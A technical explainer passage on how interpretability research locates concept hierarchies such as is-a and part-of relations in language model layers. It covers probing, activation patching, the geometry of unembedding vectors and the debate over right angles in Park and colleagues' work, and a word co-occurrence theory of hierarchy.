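# Where in a language model's layers concept hierarchies are encoded

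## Concept hierarchies, layers and what it means to encode a relation

A concept hierarchy arranges concepts so that broader ones include narrower ones. For example, animals include dogs, and dogs include beagles. Large language models can complete sentences about these relations, so information about them must exist somewhere in the models' numerical parameters. The models process text through a stack of similar stages called layers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have looked for the layers that hold this information. Where they find it depends a good deal on what they measure, and they use the word "encode" for several different findings.

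### Is-a and part-of

Is-a is the relation of category membership. A beagle is a dog and a dog is an animal, or, as *ExpertLens* (2025) puts it, all dogs are animals. Linguists call the more general term the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym, so "dog" is a hyponym of "animal" and a hypernym of "beagle". Studies of language models often extend is-a to individuals, such as Babe Ruth, who is a baseball player but not a kind of baseball player.

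The part-of relation links a part, called the meronym, to its whole, called the holonym. For example, Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) uses chains like this one, whose upper steps follow the United Nations' division of the world into regions.

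The phrase "part of" covers two different relations, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is a loose generalization about kinds of object. For example, a wheel is part of a car, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) includes a test item on what a wall is part of. These generalizations have exceptions, since many wheels belong to bicycles and a wall may stand alone. The other relation links one particular place to another that contains it, as with Osaka, and has no exceptions.

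The relations also differ in whether they are transitive, meaning that they carry over from one link of a chain to the next. Is-a is transitive. If beagles are dogs and dogs are animals, then beagles must be animals. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) state in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* that the relation between part and whole is not transitive. A finger is part of a violinist and the violinist is part of an orchestra, but nobody would call the finger part of the orchestra. Their rule does not hold for places, though, since Osaka is in Japan, Japan is in Eastern Asia, and so Osaka is in Eastern Asia. A study of wheels and cars may therefore find different things in a model than a study of cities and countries, even if both relations are labelled "part-of".

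A concept's level is the number of steps between it and the root of its hierarchy. The root is at level 0, Asia at level 1, Eastern Asia at 2, Japan at 3 and Osaka at 4. Many papers, including that of Sakata and colleagues, call this number "depth", but "level" is safer because "depth" can be confused with the unrelated depth of a layer in the model.

### WordNet as an answer key

To test whether a model holds a hierarchy, researchers need an independent record of the right answers. For is-a relations between English words, they mostly use WordNet, a lexical database built by hand at Princeton. It groups words into senses and links the senses by is-a, part-of and other relations, but some of its properties make it awkward to use as an answer key.

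WordNet links word senses, but a language model receives strings of letters, and the same string can have several senses. "Bank" has one hypernym as a financial institution and another as the side of a river. Some researchers avoid the problem by testing only words with a single sense, but Cao and colleagues object that most words in ordinary text have several. Others use sentences annotated with the intended sense. This is better, but it makes the model's vector for the word depend on the rest of the sentence.

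The hierarchy is also not a strict tree. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023) shows "dog" with two parents, "canine" and "domestic animal". The number of steps from "dog" up to "animal" can depend on which parent is used, so researchers testing whether a model represents a word's level have to choose a path. Sakata and colleagues avoid this problem by using data in which every concept has exactly one parent.

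WordNet's categories do not always match the ones people use. WordNet puts "hound" and "hunting dog" between "beagle" and "dog", so a model that completes "a beagle is a" with "dog" has skipped two levels of its hierarchy, even though the answer is correct in ordinary usage. When a study fails to find a relation that WordNet lists, the problem may be in the model, the method or the database.

### One prompt, layer by layer

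A language model might continue the prompt "Osaka is part of" with "Japan". The models discussed here are mostly decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design in full.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If "Osaka" is one token, the prompt has four. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses example sizes of about 50,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 768 numbers for each vector. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears in several of the studies on hierarchy,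 has vectors of 4,096 numbers. These vectors don't yet depend on context, so the vector for "Osaka" is the same whether the sentence concerns geography or food (some models add a second vector that marks the token's position).

Then the layers begin. Each layer takes the current vector at every token position, the hidden state, and adds something to it in two steps. Write $h_{\ell}$ for the hidden states after layer $\ell$, with $h_0$ for the embeddings. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

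$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Attn is attention, which brings in information from other token positions. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so the state after layer 12 is the original embedding plus the outputs of all twelve layers. A word's vector therefore changes at every layer.

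A token's hidden state also changes with position, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If "Osaka" occurs twice in a text, the two occurrences have different words before them, so their hidden states diverge over the layers. In the four-token prompt, "Osaka" comes first, so its hidden states are identical in "Osaka is part of" and "Osaka is famous for". Any information about Japan in those states is therefore there regardless of which relation the prompt goes on to specify. (Researchers often put worked examples before the question, in which case the state at "Osaka" can reflect the examples.) *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position, here "of", can draw on the whole prompt. The model makes its prediction at that position.

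For that prediction it uses a second table, the unembedding matrix, which again has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the last hidden state $h_L$ at the last position (LN below) and multiplies it with each of these vectors in turn. The score for "Japan" is

$$s_{\mathrm{Japan}} = u_{\mathrm{Japan}} \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_L),$$

where $u_{\mathrm{Japan}}$ is the unembedding vector of "Japan". A function called softmax turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities, and "Japan" comes out on top if its vector fits the final state best. The unembedding vectors are part of the model's fixed weights and stay the same for every prompt. In some models the embedding and unembedding matrices are one and the same, an arrangement that *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) describes as tying.

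"The model's vector for dog" can therefore mean an entry in the embedding matrix, an entry in the unembedding matrix, or any of many hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so even the four-token prompt about Osaka produces 128 hidden states besides the four embeddings. The unembedding matrix comes after all 32 layers. It has no entry for "Babe Ruth" because each entry is for a single token and the name has several.

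Language models can have different numbers of layers, so layer numbers are not always directly comparable between them. It helps to compare relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 12 has a relative depth of 0.43 in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, and 0.30 in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, which has 40.

### Three claims in one word

Suppose someone writes that layer 12 encodes the hierarchy. The weakest thing this can mean is that the parent can be decoded there: given the hidden state for "Osaka" after layer 12, some procedure outside the model can work out "Japan". The usual procedure is a probe, a small classifier. Researchers run many words through the model, save the hidden states from one layer, and train the probe to predict a label from them while leaving the model itself alone. A linear probe does no more than multiply the state by a matrix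 and add a constant,

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{\ell} + b),$$

and its accuracy on examples outside the training set is the measure of how much it can read. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, illustrates the idea with a probe that receives the vectors for "New York City" in a sentence and has to answer that this is a location.

A high probe score doesn't necessarily show that a model encodes a relation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead detect the identity of the word. The same can easily happen with hierarchies, because the states for "beagle" and "salmon" differ, and a probe trained on both can memorize a list of words and their categories. Barez and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't show the information is absent either, because the probe may have been too simple to extract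 it. A more powerful probe raises the opposite concern, that it computes the answer itself instead of finding it in the model's state.

A more specific claim is that the vectors at layer 12 form a geometric pattern that mirrors the hierarchy. Cao and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the words in a given relation to a target word occupy one region of the space, separated by a flat boundary from the regions of other relations. Sakata and colleagues look for a single linear map that takes every child in a domain to its parent. The directions for broad and narrow categories might also be at right angles, as Park and colleagues (2025) propose for the unembedding matrix. If a flat boundary exists, a linear probe can find it, so a relation with that pattern is decodable. But a relation can be decodable without any such pattern, because a flexible enough probe can learn the parents of any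 set of words whose vectors differ, however those vectors are arranged.

On the strongest reading of "encodes", the model uses the information, for example by using the state at layer 12 to produce the word "Japan". Neither claim above establishes this. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy example in which a probe can read the correct answer from the hidden state, but the model's answer doesn't depend on it. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final hidden state equal $Z$, so that a probe reads it perfectly. Let the model's score for answer 0 be 0 and its score for answer 1 be $Z - 2$. The second score is then either −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model answers 0 every time.

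The standard way to test whether a model uses a relation it encodes is to intervene with activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting some of the activations (the model's internal values) in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". To test a hierarchy, one could run "Osaka is part of" and save the hidden state for "Osaka" after layer 12, then run "Lyon is part of" and replace the state for "Lyon" at the same layer with the saved one. If the model now answers "Japan" instead of "France", the state at that layer and position was enough to change the answer.

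If patching the city's position at layer 12 changes the answer to "Japan", that does not show that the model had computed the country by that layer. Patching the same position at layer 0, before any layer has run, also changes the answer to "Japan", because it amounts to replacing the word "Lyon" with "Osaka" in the prompt. The patch copies the whole saved state, including the city's name, and later layers can derive the country from the name. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, since the model may hold the same information in more than one place. The layer from which patching the city's position stops having any effect is more informative, because by then later positions have already received the information used for the answer.

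## Hierarchy in the unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix is a convenient place to look for a concept hierarchy because its vectors don't depend on the prompt. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) propose that is-a relations appear there as right angles, so that the vector for a category such as "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between it and the vector for a narrower category such as "mammal". They derive this from a definition of when a vector represents a category, and test it on 957 WordNet categories. The result depends on how one measures angles between tokens, and critics have objected that the chosen measure produces right angles for almost any list of words.

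### Choosing an inner product

Write $h$ for the rescaled last hidden state and $u_y$ for the unembedding vector of token $y$, so that the token's score is their inner product, $h \cdot u_y$. Softmax then gives

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h \cdot u_{y'}}}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

$$\log \frac{P(\mathrm{dog})}{P(\mathrm{cat})} = h \cdot (u_{\mathrm{dog}} - u_{\mathrm{cat}}).$$

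A model's predictions depend on the inner products between a state and the unembedding vectors, not on the angles between unembedding vectors. Suppose that $u_{\mathrm{dog}} = (1, 0)$ and $u_{\mathrm{cat}} = (0, 1)$, which are perpendicular, and that the state is $(2, 3)$. The scores are 2 and 3. If the vector for "cat" changes to $(1, 1)$ and the state changes to $(2, 1)$, the scores stay the same, but the angle between "dog" and "cat" shrinks to 45 degrees. The same scores can be kept for any state by replacing $(a, b)$ with $(a, b - a)$. Two models could therefore behave identically and differ on whether "dog" and "cat" are perpendicular.

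Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$, and every state by the inverse transpose of $A$, does not change the model's probabilities. Neither does subtracting a fixed vector from all the unembedding vectors, because this shifts all the scores by the same amount. Conversely, *All or None* (2024) proves that if two models agree on the inner products between states and differences of unembedding vectors, their representations are related by a linear map. Such a map keeps straight lines straight but can change the angles between them.

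Park and colleagues settle the angles by appeal to meaning. Some concepts vary independently of each other. A text can switch from French to English, for example, without switching from a man to a woman. They call such concepts causally separable, and they want an inner product under which the directions for two such concepts are perpendicular. Their estimate of one comes from whitening, a standard statistical transformation:

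$$g_y = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1/2}\,(u_y - \bar{u}).$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary, and $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. After whitening, the token vectors are centered on the origin and vary equally in every direction. The mean and covariance weight every token equally, so a rare word has as much influence as "the".

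When Park and colleagues only centered the vectors of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, without rescaling them, the right angles between parents and the steps to their children disappeared. Ordinary angles can still carry some meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unrelated concepts tend to be nearly perpendicular in models like LLaMA-2 without a special inner product, even though the training objective doesn't determine those angles. But that observation doesn't cover the angles between a parent and the steps to its own children.

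### A vector for "animal"

Park and colleagues define a category's vector by its effect when added to the hidden state. Adding the vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely in every context. It must also not affect other concepts, including causally separable ones, such as the language of the text, and finer distinctions among animals, such as mammal versus bird.

Under the second requirement, every animal word must have the same inner product with the animal vector, and all other words must share a lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. If "dog" had a larger inner product with the vector than "cat" did, adding the vector would raise the score of "dog" more and shift the odds between them. Park and colleagues expect training to make these values only approximately equal, but clustered tightly enough to separate animal words from the rest.

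The definition gives a concept's vector a direction but no length. The paper sets the length so that a member's inner product with the vector equals the vector's squared length. Without fixed lengths, subtracting the vector for "animal" from the vector for "mammal" wouldn't be meaningful.

To estimate the vector for a real category, they collect its member tokens and use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding the direction that best separates groups. Let $m$ be the average of the members' whitened vectors and $C$ the covariance among the members. Then

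$$d = \frac{C^{+} m}{\lVert C^{+} m \rVert}, \qquad v = (d \cdot m)\, d,$$

where $C^{+}$ is a generalized inverse of $C$. Multiplying by it gives less weight to directions in which the members differ from one another and more weight to what they share. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 coordinates and a category may have only 50 words, so the covariance needs a statistical correction for small samples. The plain average $m$ would be a simpler estimate, but words then vary more in how strongly they project onto it.

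### Why the angles should be right angles

The intuition behind the result is that making "animal" likelier should not change the odds of a bird against a mammal. It is easiest to check with three-dimensional vectors. Let every mammal word have the whitened vector $(3, 0, 0)$, every bird word $(0, 3, 0)$ and every fish word $(0, 0, 3)$, and put all other words at the origin. The vectors that fit the definition are

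$$v_{\mathrm{animal}} = (1, 1, 1), \qquad v_{\mathrm{mammal}} = (3, 0, 0), \qquad v_{\mathrm{bird}} = (0, 3, 0).$$

Every animal word has an inner product of 3 with the animal vector, which is also that vector's squared length.

In the state $(1, 0, 0)$, "dog" scores 3, while "sparrow", "trout" and "stone" score 0. Adding the animal vector gives $(2, 1, 1)$, and the scores become 6 for "dog", 3 for "sparrow" and "trout", and 0 for "stone". The lead of "dog" over "stone" doubles, but its lead over "sparrow" stays at 3, so the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" remain $e^3$, or about 20 to 1.

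The step from animal to mammal is $(3, 0, 0) - (1, 1, 1) = (2, -1, -1)$. Adding this vector to the state would raise "dog" by 6 and lower "sparrow" and "trout" by 3 each, so it is the direction that sets mammals against other animals. Its inner product with the animal vector is $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. The general statement is

$$v_{\mathrm{parent}} \cdot (v_{\mathrm{child}} - v_{\mathrm{parent}}) = 0.$$

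If this product were not zero, the animal vector would point partly along the direction that separates mammals from other animals, so adding it would change the odds of mammals relative to other animals.

The requirement about odds concerns a category vector and the differences between tokens. To derive an angle between two category vectors from it, Park and colleagues need the inner product from whitening, which lets them treat states and tokens as points in one space. Linear directions for concepts would not be enough, because *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features can have almost parallel vectors unless the vectors that represent them and the vectors that read them out are also required to have lengths close to 1.

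It follows that the animal vector is also perpendicular to the difference between any two of its children, such as $(3, -3, 0)$ for mammal and bird, and that successive steps down the tree are perpendicular to each other. A narrow category's vector is therefore the sum of a broad one and a series of steps at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem, vectors get longer as categories get narrower. In the example, the squared length grows from 3 for animal to 9 for mammal because the step between them has a squared length of 6.

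A concept with several alternatives, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, is represented by a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the alternatives' vectors. In this example the polytope is a triangle, and the animal vector is perpendicular to it. Four alternatives would usually give a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove that the polytope is a simplex, the simplest possible shape of this kind, if the model can produce any mixture of probabilities over the alternatives.

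Park and colleagues expect siblings to have similar vectors because they share their parent's component, but the theorem's right angles alone do not guarantee this. In the example, the mammal and bird vectors are perpendicular to each other even though both contain $(1, 1, 1)$ as a component.

### The WordNet experiments

Park and colleagues run their main experiments on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. In an appendix, they repeat the noun experiments on LLaMA-3-8B and find largely the same results. For each sense in WordNet, they gather the words that belong to it or to any sense below it, so "dog" counts towards both "mammal" and "animal". They add plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, then keep the senses with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which leaves 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs.

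Park and colleagues first test whether category vectors exist. With 2,048 coordinates, almost any 100 words will project equally onto some direction, so a good fit to the words used for fitting is not evidence of a category vector. They therefore estimate each vector from 70% of a category's words and check it on the other 30%. They divide each word's inner product with the vector by the vector's squared length, so that a perfect member gets 1 and a non-member gets 0. In their plots, held-out members average near 1 and random words near 0 for most categories. When they shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that the words under "mammal" have unrelated vectors, the average for held-out members also falls to about 0.

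They then add the vector for a contrast between two broad categories and measure how the gap between two words' scores changes on average across word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change for words in that contrast | Contrast at a lower level | Change for words in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 | crystal to food | 0.38 |
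| scientist to contestant | 14.42 | athlete to player | −0.15 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average gap between mammal and reptile words hardly changes, but the changes have a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs still shift by a factor of three or more. The test is also less demanding than it sounds. Adding a vector changes the gap between two scores by the same amount in every state, so the figures come from arithmetic on the matrix and involve no generated text. Park and colleagues also estimated these vectors from the full word lists, which include the words they then scored.

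The cosine between two categories' vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Categories that are close together in WordNet, including siblings, have similar vectors. With shuffled word vectors, parents still resemble their children because their word lists overlap, but siblings no longer resemble each other.

Finally, they subtract each parent's vector from its child's and compute the cosine between the result and the parent's vector. The cosine is close to 0 across both the noun and verb hierarchies, as the theorem predicts.

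### Right angles for nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these right angles provide little information about language. They reran the original code on two new sets of words. One contained emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness, and the other had five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated objects each. Both sets produced plots much like those for animals, as did the animal words when a random, untrained unembedding matrix replaced Gemma's.

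Their explanation is that whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles, and that vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with a vocabulary of six letters, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is also a "lant". The paper adds the three letter vectors to get the vector for "blegg" and states that it is perpendicular to the step from "blegg" to "lant". For letter vectors of length 1, the dot product is actually $1 - 3 = -2$ with the sum, but $\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{3} = 0$ with the average. The average is also closer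 to Park and colleagues' estimator, so the objection still holds despite the error. The earlier example with mammals, birds and fish supports the same objection, because its arithmetic doesn't depend on the words being about animals.

Park replied in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines, and said that the second version of the paper added them. He also objected to the emotion plot because the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. Using their word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, an angle of about 77 degrees. The theory doesn't predict the opposite directions that the critics had expected, because sadness and joy are both emotions and share whatever emotion words have in common. It also allows steering a model both ways, which the critics had feared it ruled out, because one can add or subtract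 the difference between the two vectors.

Some of the new baselines provide stronger evidence than others. One replaces each parent with a randomly chosen category, which moves the cosine far from 0. Park and colleagues take this as evidence against an explanation from high-dimensional geometry, but unrelated vectors would give the same result. If $w$ and $r$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $w - r$ and $r$ is −0.71, because $-r$ is part of the difference. The baseline does show that a child's vector contains its real parent's vector in the right proportion, but random vectors also have that property when the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

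The shuffled baseline confirms this. With shuffled vectors and complete word lists, the cosine between the parent and the step to the child is again close to 0. Park and colleagues explain this using the example of a child list {dog, sandwich, running} and a parent list that adds {France, scientist, diamond}. The longer list's average vector is perpendicular to the step from it to the shorter list's average, for the same reason as with the bleggs. The critics were right that the right angle follows from one list containing the other, whatever the words mean.

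Park and colleagues address this by estimating every category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample is no longer a subset of its parent's. The shuffled cosines then fall to around −0.2, while those from the real matrix stay near 0. Noise alone would produce roughly this negative value. For plain averages of random, nearly perpendicular vectors, the expected cosine is $-0.3/\sqrt{r - 0.4}$, where $r$ is the number of words in the parent divided by the number in the child. That gives −0.24 for a parent twice the size of its child. The cosines for real categories stay near 0 because their members have something in common that any large sample picks up. The comparison with the baseline therefore shows that animal words share a component and mammal words share a further one, as the held-out words also showed.

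The evidence for the polytopes is weaker. Any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and the critics' nonsense categories formed one too. Park replied that the contribution was giving the vectors a length, and that words should cluster at the corners, though he conceded that they are somewhat dispersed in practice.

A right angle between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors is weak evidence that a model encodes is-a relations, because arbitrary lists can produce it. Stronger evidence is that category vectors generalize to words not used to estimate them and that sibling categories have similar vectors, since shuffling destroys both patterns. Neither result explains why the matrix has this structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation based on the statistics of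 text.

### Parts and wholes

The theorem covers is-a relations because it defines a child as a category whose words are a subset of its parent's. Part-of relations generally don't fit that definition. For example, a wheel is part of a car, but the word "wheel" doesn't belong to the category of cars. Places could be made to fit, since everything located in Japan is also located in Asia, but Park and colleagues don't test them.

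Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, ask instead whether a single direction represents the part-whole relation. If one did, the difference between the vectors for "car" and "wheel" should point the same way as the difference between "bird" and "wing". They test this in the whitened embedding and unembedding matrices of Llama-2-7B and its chat version. One dataset, with 576 wholes and 1,026 parts, comes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The other, with 424 wholes and just under 1,000 parts, comes from lists of features that people had named for common objects.

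The paper finds no general part-whole relation in the embeddings. Parts specific to a class of objects do occupy coherent regions of the space, but the linear approach only partially recovers the overall concept. The abstract claims to have proved a linear organization in both matrices, but the listed findings support only the narrower conclusion.

Some of this may be because "part" has several meanings. Proietti and Lenci quote an older classification with six kinds of part-whole relation, including handle and cup, tree and forest, slice and pie, and oasis and desert. There is little reason to expect a model to represent all of these with the same direction. The classification also explains why the chain from finger to violinist to orchestra breaks, because the first step relates a component to an object and the second relates a member to a collection.

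Proietti and Lenci report that chat-trained models are much better at naming the parts of an object than at answering questions about the part-whole relation. The models also have not firmly learned that the relation runs one way, so that if a wheel is part of a car, the car can't be part of the wheel. A missing direction in the matrices may therefore partly reflect incomplete learning of the relation, as well as the limits of the method.

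### Adding attributes

Park and colleagues define a category only as a list of the words that belong to it. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that this leaves out the attributes that make something a bird, such as flying, having feathers and laying eggs. Xiong uses formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that pairs each set of objects with the attributes they all share. Adding an attribute narrows the set. Birds that also hunt are birds of prey, so "bird of prey" comes below "bird" in the hierarchy.

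In geometric terms, each attribute $m$ has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with vector $v$ has the attribute if $v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$. Each attribute cuts the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. To judge whether concept $A$ falls under concept $B$, Xiong computes how strongly each one projects onto every attribute direction, written $\pi_A(m)$ and $\pi_B(m)$, and combines the values:

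$$\mathrm{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\, \sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}.$$

The function $\phi(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$ gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in $B$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps the projections of $A$ to values between 0 and 1. Unlike cosine similarity, the measure can change when $A$ and $B$ are swapped. Suppose that flying and hunting are the only attributes, that "eagle" has the profile $(0.71, 0.71)$ and that "bird" has $(0.71, -0.71)$. Then "an eagle is a bird" scores 0.67, while "a bird is an eagle" scores 0.50.

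Xiong states his theory using the same unembedding vectors and whitened space as Park and colleagues, but his experiments analyze the last layer's hidden states rather than the unembedding matrix. He averages these states over all the tokens of a name and then over its synonyms. This allows him to include concepts with long names, such as "German shepherd dog", but the average then includes the state at "German", which the model computes before it processes "shepherd".

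The experiments cover LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, using WordNet concepts for animals, plants, food, events and cognition. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o proposed them and labeled every object. For attributes of animals, the fitted directions reach F1 scores of 82 to 83 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect), against about 45 for random directions. For events, the fitted directions reach 70 to 72. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, some of which could be wrong in ways the tested models share.

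The test against WordNet's own hierarchy is more relevant to is-a relations. There the inclusion score does best on animals with LLaMA, with an F1 of 77.1 against 47.3 for the random baseline. On plants with Mistral it scores 57.1, below the 60.5 from category averages, although Xiong writes that it beats the simpler baselines in every domain. Some of the combined concepts are also odd. The intersection of "horse" and "zebra" should contain things that are both, but the top results are "horse", "pony" and "stallion". The method seems to capture a good deal of resemblance along with category membership.

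### One vector per token

In the unembedding matrix, all the senses of a word like "bank" share one vector, with no surrounding sentence to separate them. Park and colleagues use only tokens that begin with a space, which marks the start of a word in Gemma's vocabulary, so names that need several tokens are excluded. The critics add that the approach has no obvious way to handle concepts such as truthfulness or sycophancy, which no single next word expresses.

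The 50-word minimum also excludes narrow categories. "Beagle" can contribute to the vector for a broader category, but too few words fall under it for it to have its own vector. The experiments therefore test how broad categories nest inside one another, not whether the matrix links "beagle" to "dog".

The analysis also gives no information about depth. Park and colleagues treat all the layers together as one function that turns a text into a final state. They justify whitening by the softmax that links this state to the tokens, and they write that the technique "only works for the final layer representation". They leave the geometry of earlier layers open. The animal vector gives the direction in which the final state would have to move to make animal words more probable. Finding out whether the state at layer 12 already points that way requires measurements at that layer, which layer-by-layer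 probes provide.

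## What word co-occurrence predicts

Words close together in WordNet tend to appear close together in text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* argues that this tendency alone can arrange word vectors hierarchically, even when the vectors come from a method with no layers. If a fixed table of word vectors already contains the hierarchy, finding it at layer 12 of a language model doesn't show that the first twelve layers created it.

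### From counts to vectors

The theory concerns word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one fixed vector for each word from the words around it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. If the two words met only by chance, $P_{ij}$ would equal the product $P_i P_j$. Let $r$ be $P_{ij}$ divided by that product. The theory works with a matrix $M$ whose entries are

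$$M_{ij} = 2\,\frac{r - 1}{r + 1}.$$

The entry in $M$ for two words is 0 if they co-occur exactly as often as expected by chance, 1 if they co-occur three times as often as that, and never more than 2. To a good approximation, word2vec's training makes the inner product of two words' vectors equal to their entry in $M$.

The central assumption is that this entry depends only on the number of steps between the two words in WordNet, and falls as that number grows. The paper checks this on English Wikipedia, after deleting every word that WordNet doesn't list as a noun and counting pairs up to 16 places apart. The average entry falls roughly as $1.967\,e^{-1.235 d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps. That gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.01 for words four steps apart. The theory doesn't account for how individual pairs vary around these averages.

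### Four words in two categories

Take "sparrow", "eagle", "trout" and "salmon", in that order. Suppose, in round numbers, that the entry is 1 for a word with itself, 0.6 for two words in the same category and 0.2 for a bird with a fish:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two categories appear as blocks of higher values along the diagonal. In a deeper tree, each block would contain smaller blocks.

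An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of four numbers, one per word, that $M$ multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue. For example, the first row of $M$ times $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ is $1 + 0.6 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 1.2$, and the other rows give 1.2, −1.2 and −1.2, so the eigenvalue is 1.2.

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.0 | none, all four words get the same value |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.2 | birds and fish |
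| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | sparrow and eagle |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.4 | trout and salmon |

The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones because of the pattern of co-occurrence. If 0.6 and 0.2 changed places, so that birds appeared with fish more often than with other birds, the eigenvalue of the bird–fish split would drop to 0, below those of the fine splits.

Each eigenvector, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's vector. "Sparrow" becomes $(0.71, 0.55, 0.45, 0)$, "eagle" $(0.71, 0.55, -0.45, 0)$ and "trout" $(0.71, -0.55, 0, 0.45)$. The inner product of "sparrow" with "eagle" is 0.6 and with "trout" 0.2, as in the matrix. With only the first two coordinates, "sparrow" and "eagle" would be identical but still differ from "trout". Word2vec vectors have far fewer coordinates than there are words, so they keep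 the broad distinctions and lose some of the finest.

The paper proves the general version for trees that include the category words and in which every category has two branches of the same shape. Swapping the two branches leaves all distances unchanged, so each eigenvector can either have the same values on both branches or give them opposite signs. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is positive for every word. Among the leading splits, a split higher in the tree has an eigenvalue at least as large as one lower down. The proof extends to trees with any fixed number of branches per category, but WordNet is irregular, so the theory is only an approximation for most of it.

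### Tests on sampled trees

To get trees of the right shape, the paper keeps only the parent farthest from the root for each WordNet sense. It then restricts the vocabulary to 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma 2B and each stand for one sense. From these, it samples 15-word trees with three levels below the root. Only 21 root words, including "organism" and "cognition", have enough descendants, and each contributes up to 5,000 trees.

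The measure of fit compares the top $k$ eigenvectors from the real word vectors, the columns of $U_k$, with the top $k$ that the theory predicts, the columns of $V_k$:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_k^{\top} V_k \rVert_F^2.$$

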